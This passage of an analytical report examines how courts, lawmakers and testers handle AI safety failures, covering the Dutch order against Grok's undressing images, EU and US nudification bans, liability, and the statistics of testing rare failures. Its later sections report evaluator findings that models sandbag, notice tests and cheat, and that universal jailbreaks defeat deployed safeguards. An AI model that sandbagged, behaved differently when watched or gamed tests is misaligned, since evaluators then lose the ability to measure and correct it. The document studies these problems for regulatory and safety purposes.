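Offlimits' evidence about children was weaker. It submitted images of a fictional girl who it said looked about 14. The judge could not establish her age and left the legal status of the images open, but accepted that users could push at the limits. This was enough because Offlimits only had to raise justified doubt about the safeguards. The companies then had to show concretely that the safeguards worked, and they did not. It is sensible to ask an outsider for one good test and then put the burden of proof on the company, which has all the rest of the data. Campaigners who ask for proof before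 sale make the same argument. A court holding a full trial might still have asked Offlimits for more evidence.

xAI also argued that users generate the images and that Grok is merely their tool. The judge replied that a company can be the right target of an order whether or not it is liable for the images. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it was the appropriate party to prevent them. The judge left the question of liability open, and no victim received any money.

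The order of 26 March bans xAI from using Grok to undress people who live in the Netherlands without their express consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material there. X Corp. and the Irish company may not offer Grok on X while it breaches these bans, although the judge applied only the undressing ban to X Corp. because of limits on Dutch jurisdiction. Each of the three companies must also confirm in writing to Offlimits that it has complied and explain how. Each owes €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it fails to do so, up to €10 million.

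A daily penalty creates different incentives from damages. Ten thousand images in a day cost xAI no more than one, so a filter that prevents nearly all of them saves the company money only if whole days pass without a failure. The penalty stops growing after 100 days of breach. By then the three companies together would have paid €30 million, and Offlimits would have to ask a court for more. Under Dutch law the money goes to the party that won the order, and Hoving said he would spend it on further lawsuits.

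The ban's wording protects only people living in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. A company that can't tell who lives in the Netherlands has to protect everyone to be sure of complying. Offlimits's lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, that the companies must withdraw the function worldwide.

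### If perfect compliance is impossible

The judge ordered a result, although the companies had said that nobody could guarantee one. Near the end of the judgment, the judge briefly answered that if xAI and the Irish company really make it impossible for people to generate and spread these images, "as they themselves claim", they will owe nothing. Offlimits's English translation begins this sentence with "As", and so seems to accept that the companies had already done it, but the Dutch original (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) has "Als", which here means "if".

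This holds the companies to their categorical denial, but it doesn't address their other argument, that no filter is perfect. If that were true, an honest company that had done everything it could would still owe €100,000 on any day when one picture got through.

Dutch law has a partial remedy, which the judge did not mention. Under Article 611d of the Code of Civil Procedure, the court that imposed a penalty may lift, suspend or reduce it if the company applies and cannot comply. The court cannot cancel sums the company owed before compliance became impossible. The Benelux Court of Justice, which interprets the rule for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, held in 1986 that "impossible" includes cases where it would be unreasonable to ask for more effort and care than the party has already shown. The Dutch Supreme Court has also long read broadly worded bans as covering only acts that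 are breaches beyond serious doubt. That reading might protect xAI over a picture like that of the fictional girl.

So the order is somewhat less absolute than it looks. However, xAI would probably struggle to use Article 611d, because it can obviously comply by stopping Grok from editing photographs of people. xAI said it was technically impossible to guarantee the filter while keeping the feature, but a court can reasonably tell a company to give up a feature it cannot make safe. This works for undressing pictures, since few people would miss the function. A similar order against a general chatbot for giving bad medical advice would be much harder to obey without shutting the chatbot down.

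The order's reach also depends on what counts as a breach. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, summarises the order as barring X from offering Grok for as long as people can use it to make illegal images. On that reading, X would be in breach even if nobody had made one. The text of the order bars X from offering Grok while Grok is acting in breach of the ban, which suggests that someone has to produce an image first. For a company with a good but imperfect filter, the difference could decide whether it owes the penalty every day or only on days when the filter fails.

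xAI must confirm compliance in writing, but it could not truthfully promise that no such picture would ever appear, because it had told a judge that a 100% guarantee is impossible. It could state that it had switched the function off on a certain date. If it kept the function, it could describe the filters and report its test results, but Offlimits might reply that this confirmed only an effort to comply.

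Hoving said after the ruling that he was "100 percent certain" the makers of Grok would appeal. Parties have four weeks to appeal this type of judgment, and nobody appears to have reported an appeal.

### Promises to governments in Asia

Indonesia and Malaysia dealt with the same images faster, by blocking Grok in the second week of January 2026, and the Philippines soon did the same. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month after assurances about new safeguards. Indonesia's communications ministry restored access on 1 February, after X Corp. sent it a letter setting out steps to prevent misuse.

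The letter to Indonesia is the closest of these assurances to a written undertaking. As the ministry described it, X Corp. listed measures it would take but did not guarantee that Grok would never produce another such image. The ministry restored access conditionally and said it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

The value of a promise like this depends largely on whether the government is willing to act on it. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge that AI companies had just signed at the White House. By Krishnan's account, he said that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. The Indonesian letter may have been no more binding in law, but Indonesia had already shown that it would cut off the service without waiting for a victim to sue or a judge to put a value on the harm. But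 an official who can block a service overnight can also do so for bad reasons, and the company has much less chance to argue back than it had in Amsterdam.

### Europe's ban on nudification tools

The European Union has since banned AI systems that make these images. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, added the ban to the AI Act. It took effect on 2 December, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

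The main provision, reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), reads like an absolute rule. It prohibits anyone from selling or using a system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, it would make any image generator illegal if it produced a single such picture.

Other parts of the text prevent this. *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, interprets the ban as applying to a provider in two cases. In the first, the system is intended to make such images. In the second, the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable technical safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. An app sold for undressing people is therefore illegal however well it is run,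 while a general image generator with reasonable safeguards is legal even if those safeguards sometimes fail.

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* differs slightly in treating missing safeguards as a separate ground, and says that the measures must be "reasonable and adequate" to "reliably prevent" such images. A company could satisfy "reasonable" with a filter as good as its competitors', but if that filter often failed, it would not satisfy "reliably". Still, neither summary supports a duty to prevent every image. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

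xAI could thus defend itself under the AI Act with an argument that did not help it in Amsterdam, namely that its safeguards are reasonable though imperfect. The Dutch order should survive this, because the judge based it on data protection and Dutch tort law, which the AI Act leaves in place. The stakes under the Act are higher too. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and The Brussels Times reports that individuals and organisations can also go directly to court.

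A stricter Minnesota law, which took effect in August, forbids website operators and software developers to let users create such images of identifiable people. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 and that victims can seek damages. xAI sued, claiming the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September, but on 2 October an appeals court put it on hold during the company's appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is not much of a guide to whether an American legislature can demand a result.

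xAI had become more careful with its words by then. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*, the company told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections", and it was also suing users who it says got around them. Those statements are consistent, since a rigorous protection can still fail. "Categorically" had left no room for that.

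### Penalties for claiming too much

The Amsterdam judge imposed a penalty payment partly because the companies had kept up a flat denial, even though their own arguments and the facts gave cause for concern. A more candid letter would have removed that reason for the penalty, though it might not have prevented the order.

Regulators can also penalise an exaggerated claim directly, without finding a victim or deciding what an injury is worth.

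In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The agency alleged that Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the agency, the scanners had missed knives and guns and raised alarms over laptops and water bottles. In one school a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine.

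Evolv's alleged claim was close to absolute, and one missed knife was enough to disprove it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records, made a more precise claim. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.) Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a settlement in September 2024, Pieces denied breaking the law and paid nothing. It agreed that if it advertised such figures again, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them.

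The Pieces settlement is probably the better model for AI safety claims. A claim that errors stay below a certain rate sounds scientific, but a hospital can't check it without knowing which errors count as "severe", who looked for them and in how many summaries. A company could quote almost any rate by leaving out inconvenient cases. The FTC made a similar point in 2025, when it alleged that Workado's tool for detecting AI-written text, which the company claimed was 98% accurate, was 53% accurate on ordinary writing.

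California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the idea to catastrophic risk. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they are following their published safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

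An unsupported claim that a model "cannot" help anyone build a biological weapon is therefore a legal risk under SB 53 as well as consumer law. The maximum penalty is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a finding that it had lied about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more in other ways. The law covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, so it would not have applied to xAI's denials about sexual images.

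A company can avoid all these penalties by claiming nothing. A law that punishes false statements but requires no disclosure gives a silent firm an advantage over one that publishes an honest failure rate. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework and reports on their models, but developers can still write these vaguely. Officials who want useful numbers will have to require specific ones. The Pieces settlement doesn't require them, because the company can stop advertising its error rate.

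### Catastrophes and insurance

The obvious objection to making companies pay for failures is that some harms, such as human extinction, are too large to compensate. Even a much smaller disaster would bankrupt the company responsible, which can pay no more than its assets are worth.

Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a common figure in American cost-benefit analysis, the damage would be $10 trillion and the expected damage $1 billion. Society should be willing to spend up to $1 billion to remove the danger. But a company worth $100 billion can pay at most 1% of the damage, so liability gives it a reason to spend only about $10 million.

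Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and an affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, proposed a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the example, suppose the model has a 10% chance of causing such an accident first. If the company had to pay an extra $9.9 billion for that accident, its expected bill would rise by $990 million, to the full $1 billion. It would then have to take the catastrophe into account while it still had the money to pay. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

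The break-in at Hugging Face is roughly the sort of warning Weil has in mind. Hawley suggested that a comparable failure in another industry would lead to recalls or lawsuits. But American judges could not easily award the damages Weil's formula requires. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss. If an incident like this cost the victim $5 million, that guideline would allow about $45 million. Legislators would probably have to change the law first, though the limit comes from the Constitution.

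Another problem with the formula matters more to the overall case for liability. The court cannot calculate the $9.9 billion without the one-in-10,000 figure. The witnesses in New York could not supply such a number for their own systems, and a jury is unlikely to do better. Courts can set damages without a forecast when the harm has already happened and can be valued. For a catastrophe, they need the same estimate as an acceptable-risk rule, but they seek it only after an accident, from people who know less about the system.

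Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers will produce the estimate, because they lose money if they get it wrong. Boiler insurance is a good precedent. After a series of deadly boiler explosions, engineers in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. It inspected the boilers it insured, which helped to make them safer. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover an AI company that had not tested its filters, or charge it more. But boiler insurers had many explosions to learn from. In 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

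When insurers hesitate to cover a risk, governments tend to cap companies' liability for it, as the United States did with nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors if they faced unlimited claims. The operator of a large plant must now buy $500 million of insurance, and all operators share the cost of a larger accident through a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, so victims and taxpayers would bear most of the loss from an American accident on that scale.

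Such a cap would get AI companies insured and some victims of a moderate accident paid quickly, but it would do little about the worst accidents. An insurer whose liability is capped at $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to insist on a safeguard that matters only for the larger one.

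## What testing can show about rare failures

A court can count failures after they happen, but the other three approaches require evidence beforehand, and their supporters disagree about how much of it testing can supply. Supporters of an acceptable-risk rule need tests to show that a system is within the limit. People who want proof of no harm object that no number of tests rules out the next failure, and supporters of formal verification want proofs for much the same reason. Part of this dispute has an exact answer, because we can calculate how much a run of tests without failures proves.

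### The limit after a clean run

Suppose a filter fails on a fraction p of requests, and testers draw n requests at random from the ones users send. The chance that the filter handles all of them correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. Statisticians conventionally rule out every value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

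(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. The last column of the table assumes that a person takes ten seconds to check each answer and works 2,000 hours a year.

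| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 100 million requests | Time for one person to check the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 28 hours |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 | 1.4 years |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 | 139 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | One every ten days | About 4,200 years |

The limit of 3 failures in 10,000 is an upper bound, not an estimate of the failure rate. A filter that passes 10,000 tests may fail far less often than that, or never, and passing the tests doesn't show which. The result therefore supports neither a critic's claim that the service has 30,000 failures a day nor a company's claim that it has none.

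Running tests costs less for AI than for most products, and the service in the table handles three billion requests in a month. Most of the expense is in checking the answers, and a company will be tempted to give that job to another AI model. If the checking model detects only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it misses exactly the pictures that the filter misses, a test with no detected failures is almost no evidence that the filter works.

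Testers can run far fewer tests if they concentrate on risky requests. The image generator's bounded claim was fewer than one failure in a million requests, and supporting it takes three million tests without a failure. Suppose only one request in a thousand asks for anything sexual, and all the failures are among those. The testers then need to show a failure rate below one in a thousand for that group, which takes 3,000 tests without a failure. This works only if the other requests are as harmless as they look, but people who attack filters specialise in harmful requests that look harmless.

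If one test in n fails, testers can still bound the failure rate, but the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they need more tests to support the same limit. Repeated attempts are a bigger worry. If a company tests twenty versions of a filter that each fail 3 times in 10,000, on average one of them will pass 10,000 tests by luck. An outsider who sees only that version's results will overestimate its reliability.

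### Aircraft and cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software with no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they thought the cost of these systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

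In a popular shortcut, engineers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the flight after 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because testing reveals a bug only when it causes a failure, and the later bugs would very rarely cause one.

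Their calculations show that a system needs fewer tests if it has to act less often. Software that receives one input a month could be shown to meet the same requirement after about 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. An AI system's shutdown control, which people might use once a year, is therefore a much better candidate for this kind of testing than a filter that answers a thousand requests a second.

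Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how long a system that has not yet failed will keep working. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, n hours without a failure justify only about an even chance of another n hours without one, if nothing else is known about the system. By the same reasoning, 10,000 tests without a failure would justify only about an even chance that the filter handles the next 10,000 requests without one. The service in the table receives that many requests in about nine seconds.

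IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Regulators certify aircraft to about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and the safety record suggests they are right to. They can do this because, besides running tests, engineers examine the design until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none, which makes each test stronger evidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that the software has no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can expect about 10n more hours without one. An airline might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of flying during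 a new system's first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. The first year's flying then provides evidence about the second.

Philip Koopman, a critic Bloomfield and Rushby cite, objects that this approach exposes the first passengers to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but think the early risk is acceptable if the prior confidence is justified. They don't think engineers can have that confidence in a neural network, because nobody understands in enough detail how it works. An AI company that copied the method could run the same tests, but would lack the prior confidence that makes the results stronger evidence of safety.

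The 3/n rule also applies to products that learn from data, such as self-driving cars. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet did kill people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die.

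According to the same report, common harms can be tested over far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet did no worse. A regulator could set and check a limit on injuries years before it could draw any conclusion about deaths.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it could be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road. That is roughly what happened. Waymo's driverless taxis passed 100 million miles on public roads in 2025, enough to learn a good deal about injuries but well short of Kalra and Paddock's figure for deaths.

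### When the system or its users change

Strigini returned to this calculation in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He agreed with the conclusion but noted that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. AI companies routinely break this assumption by retraining models, rewriting filters and adding features. Strictly speaking, each change resets n to zero. A company that handled three billion requests a month and replaced its filter monthly would have to check every request to support a claim of one failure in a billion, and it would finish only when the filter was due to be replaced.

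The way people use a system also changes. X's picture-editing feature changed which requests Grok received, so a failure-free record from before the feature would have been a poor guide to the weeks after its release.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that tests of deep-learning systems can't support regulation in the way that crash tests and drug trials do. We know from physics that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will probably protect them at 30 km/h, because the forces are smaller. Doctors can apply the results of a trial to new patients of similar weight because they have a theory of how weight affects a dose. In both cases a causal theory connects the test to situations that nobody tested, and they argue that no such theory exists for neural networks.

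Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes a list of test questions, and by accident every dangerous one contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses whenever it hears "help" passes every question, but it would give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using that word. The researchers conclude that nobody can currently know whether such a test predicts future behaviour, however many questions it contains.

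The 3/n limit does not require a theory of how the product works. If testers sample at random from what children actually say to an AI toy, the limit holds even if the toy relies on an absurd rule. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, and a good trial would have been informative throughout that time. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulators manage with incomplete theories. Their argument for requiring a theory is much stronger when a regulator has made up the test questions, or when the product is used differently from the way the testers sampled. Regulators would need a theory to extend the result to next year's users, and they don't have one for AI.

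One proposal is that a person should approve every decision a deep-learning system makes in high-risk settings, and that makers of low-risk products should list the ways their products can fail and warn users that nobody can fully prevent failures. Human approval is practical in a hospital or a court, but it would be unworkable for a busy chatbot, because checking 100 million answers a day at ten seconds each would take about 35,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

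### Models that notice the test

Unlike a car, an AI model might behave more carefully because it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, covers this problem in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report focuses mainly on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A model that hid a dangerous ability this way might be released to the public without the safeguards that ability requires.

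AISI found that models told to sandbag can do so subtly enough to escape some of its detection methods. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own past tests for models that sandbagged unprompted. It found no case where a model's written reasoning showed an intention to underperform, though in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. This is mildly reassuring, but AISI acknowledges that its monitors could have missed cases. A model that doesn't write down its reasons would be particularly hard to catch.

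Models can also raise their scores by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated unprompted in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI cautioned that cheating in this sense doesn't necessarily involve an intention to deceive. A test result is a poor measure of what a model would do in use if the model cheated or did worse than it could.

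If a model recognises 90% of the tests as tests and always behaves well on those, only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the 3/n limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the clean results set no limit. Nobody knows the right percentage for any current model, so nobody can correct for it. Checking a random sample of real conversations would avoid the problem, because there is no test to recognise, but the company would have to release the system first and let someone read what its users wrote.

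### Attackers search

The 3/n limit describes requests drawn at random, which is not how people choose them when they want a filter to fail.

Suppose one input in a million gets past a filter, and people make a million attempts a day. The filter should then fail about once a day. On any given day there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, and a week without any would be surprising.

Even this calculation assumes that attackers try inputs blindly and forget the results, but someone who finds an input that works can reuse it and share it. Testers call an attack a "universal jailbreak" if it works on a wide range of harmful requests. In one recent set of tests, an attack had to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject to count as universal. For anyone with such an attack, the same filter's failure rate on those requests is more than three in four instead of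 one in a million.

Testers who study attacks usually measure how much effort the first success takes. AISI's trends report, dated 18 December 2025 according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), draws on two years of work with more than 30 models. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. Using these jailbreaks, its testers got prohibited answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

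The effort needed to defeat safeguards had grown, however. AISI compared how well two leading systems, released six months apart, withstood requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later system's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

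AISI compared only two systems, on one of the most heavily defended subjects, so the result is weak evidence of a trend. It found that attackers could often get answers to other kinds of harmful request much more easily, and that basic, widely available attacks worked on some very recent systems. More capable models were not reliably better protected, as capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

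In May 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported that AISI's testers had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The year before, it had taken seven hours, but on a different subject, so the similar times are not good evidence that progress had stopped.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that the company uses on its most capable models, have the best-known record of any deployed safeguard. When Anthropic announced them in early 2025, it reported that 4.4% of 10,000 test attacks succeeded against a model with the filters, compared with 86% without them. That is a large improvement, but 4.4% is still tens of thousands of times higher than one in a million, which gives some idea of how much more often a system can fail under deliberate attack than on ordinary requests.

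AISI reports that people had also spent more than 3,700 hours trying to defeat the filters, with only one complete success. If those hours were like independent random tests, the true rate would be below about one success per 780 hours of effort, with 95% confidence. AISI then developed an automated attack that succeeded. The human effort was good evidence of what people could do with the methods they had, but it could not set an upper limit on the success rate of a method nobody had tried.

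FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures effort in dollars. In July 2026, its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported the results of running the same automated attacks on four leading models.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
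| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI writes that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". Its figures apply only to its own tools and to an attacker who makes little effort, and it found that expertise greatly increased the number of successful attacks on some models. Even so, for safeguards that people attack on purpose, the price of an attack is probably a more useful measure than a failure rate. A regulator could require that a stated set of attacks cost at least a stated amount, and a company could honestly claim to have met that requirement. The public would still have to decide what amount is enough, since $14,000 would deter a bored teenager but would hardly deter a government or a well-funded terrorist group.

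### Do layers of safeguards fail separately?

Companies can reasonably reply that they combine several safeguards rather than depend on one filter. An attack has to get past all of them, so each extra layer should make failures rarer, even if nobody can prove a limit. AISI's results give this limited support, since the large increase in effort followed several companies' decisions to add layers.

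How much additional filters reduce failures depends on whether they miss different requests. Three filters that each miss one harmful request in a hundred will all miss only one in a million if their misses are independent, but still one in a hundred if they all miss the same requests.

Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for aircraft, where engineers had proposed running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote. Suppose each program fails on one input in a million and the system acts once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two programs fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

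In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on the same million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on at most about 170 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, because some inputs were hard to handle and separate programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

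AI safeguards have more ways to fail together than those programs did. One company often builds all the layers, using similar training data and sometimes related models. Attackers can also search for requests that every layer misses. Suppose 1% of harmful requests are of a kind that none of three filters recognises, and each filter also misses 1% of the rest at random. Tested separately, each filter misses about 2%. A company that multiplied these figures would conclude that only 8 harmful requests in a million get past all three. The true figure is about 1 in 100, more than a thousand times higher, and adding a fourth filter that misses the same kind of request would barely lower it.

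Testing can reveal this problem more easily than it can rule it out. In the example, about 100 of 10,000 harmful requests would get past all three filters, while multiplying the filters' failure rates predicts almost none. A developer could check for this by having every layer judge every test request, including those that another layer has already blocked. But a good result in a test of that size would not show that the layers fail independently at much lower rates. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the system was about a thousand times safer than it was. The only sure way to measure a very low rate of joint failure is to test the whole system, which takes as many tests as before.

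AISI's and FAR.AI's figures are for whole systems, so they measure the layers' combined performance against particular attackers but not how often the layers share a weakness.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers that work in different ways, with the simplest ones outermost. A conventional program that limits which commands an AI system can send, or how much money it can move, is unlikely to fail in the same cases as a neural network, and engineers can examine it with the methods they use for aircraft. This works well for a system that operates valves or makes payments, but much less well for a chatbot, because a simple program can't judge whether a paragraph is dangerous. The mathematical result on filters that use little computation suggests that this won't change. Self-driving cars are somewhere in between. A simple rule can keep a safe distance from the car in front, but it usually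 relies on another neural network to recognise that car.

Monitoring also reduces harm by shortening the time an attack works. Suppose someone publishes an attack and people use it to get 1,000 harmful answers a day. The total is 2,000 if the company notices and blocks the attack after two days, and 30,000 if it takes a month. The company doesn't need to know its failure rate to get this benefit. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet of systems significantly safer over time, even when some repairs are imperfect.

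A monitor catches only what it can recognise, and it may never detect an attack that one person uses only once. Repairing the model after an attack is detected also comes too late for anyone its earlier answers have harmed, which matters far more if it gave instructions for making nerve gas than if it wrote a rude poem. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't repair the copies people have downloaded. AISI found that users can cheaply undo such a model's refusal training and switch off any filters that come with it, so the people most likely to misuse the model can run it without the safeguards the developer tested.

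## How pollution differs from AI failure as a thing to measure

Someone has to notice a deployed AI system's failures before anyone can repair them. Factory pollution poses a similar problem, and regulators have had half a century to work on it. They specify which substance to measure, where it is released, how much was there before, how much is too much, how to take a sample and who must report the result, so that an inspector can check whether a factory complies. They rarely ask a factory to promise that nothing harmful will escape.

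### A pipe with a permit

The Clean Water Act forbids discharging pollutants into American waters through a pipe, ditch or other "point source" without a permit under the NPDES programme. The EPA's *NPDES Permit Basics* explains that a permit generally sets an acceptable level for a pollutant and lets the company choose the technology to achieve it. Rivera, who trains water utility staff, says operators take most samples at the outfall, where the pipe meets the stream, and send the results to the EPA.

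Federal rules for metal-finishing plants, for example, allow up to 2.61 milligrams of zinc per litre on any one day and an average of 1.48 over a month. A plant whose four samples in a month contain 1.2, 1.3, 2.0 and 1.1 milligrams per litre has an average of 1.4, so it meets both limits. If it discharges a million litres a day into a river, it legally releases an average of about 1.4 kilograms of zinc a day.

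The company takes the samples itself, but the reports are public, inspectors can visit, and falsifying a result is a crime. Anyone who finds a violation in the reports can sue, unless the EPA or the state has already acted. Permits last five years at most, although the law firm Jones Day (2025) puts the backlog at about a third of renewals.

In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the EPA had no authority to impose permit conditions that made San Francisco responsible for the quality of the water into which it discharged sewage, according to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*. One reason was that several dischargers may share a bay, and the EPA had no fair way to divide the blame among them. The agency can still limit what each pipe discharges. A law that held every AI company responsible for the total number of fake nudes online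 would also lack a fair way to divide the blame.

### Benzene at the refinery fence

Refineries are harder to monitor because most of their benzene escapes from tanks, leaking equipment, wastewater and other open sources rather than from a pipe. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Should Enhance Oversight to Ensure that All Refineries Comply* (2023) cites an estimate that these sources account for 85% of it. In 2015 the EPA therefore told refineries to put samplers all the way around their property. The agency reasoned that concentrations outside the plant were likely to be highest near ground level at the boundary (EPA, 2021).

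Each sampler is a small tube that collects benzene from the air for 14 days. The refinery subtracts the lowest reading on its fence from the highest:

Δc = highest reading − lowest reading

The subtraction provides the baseline by removing benzene that has blown in from a road or a neighbouring plant. The refinery then averages Δc over the latest 26 periods, which make up a year. An average above 9 micrograms per cubic metre exceeds the "action level".

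A refinery that exceeds it must start looking for the cause within five days of finding out, and must finish the search and make its first repairs within 45, according to EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2025). Exceeding it is not a violation, but failing to investigate or repair is. The EPA concluded its first such case in spring 2025, against a refinery whose annual average had reached 290. The company had identified a tank as the main source, taken it out of service, and then put it back.

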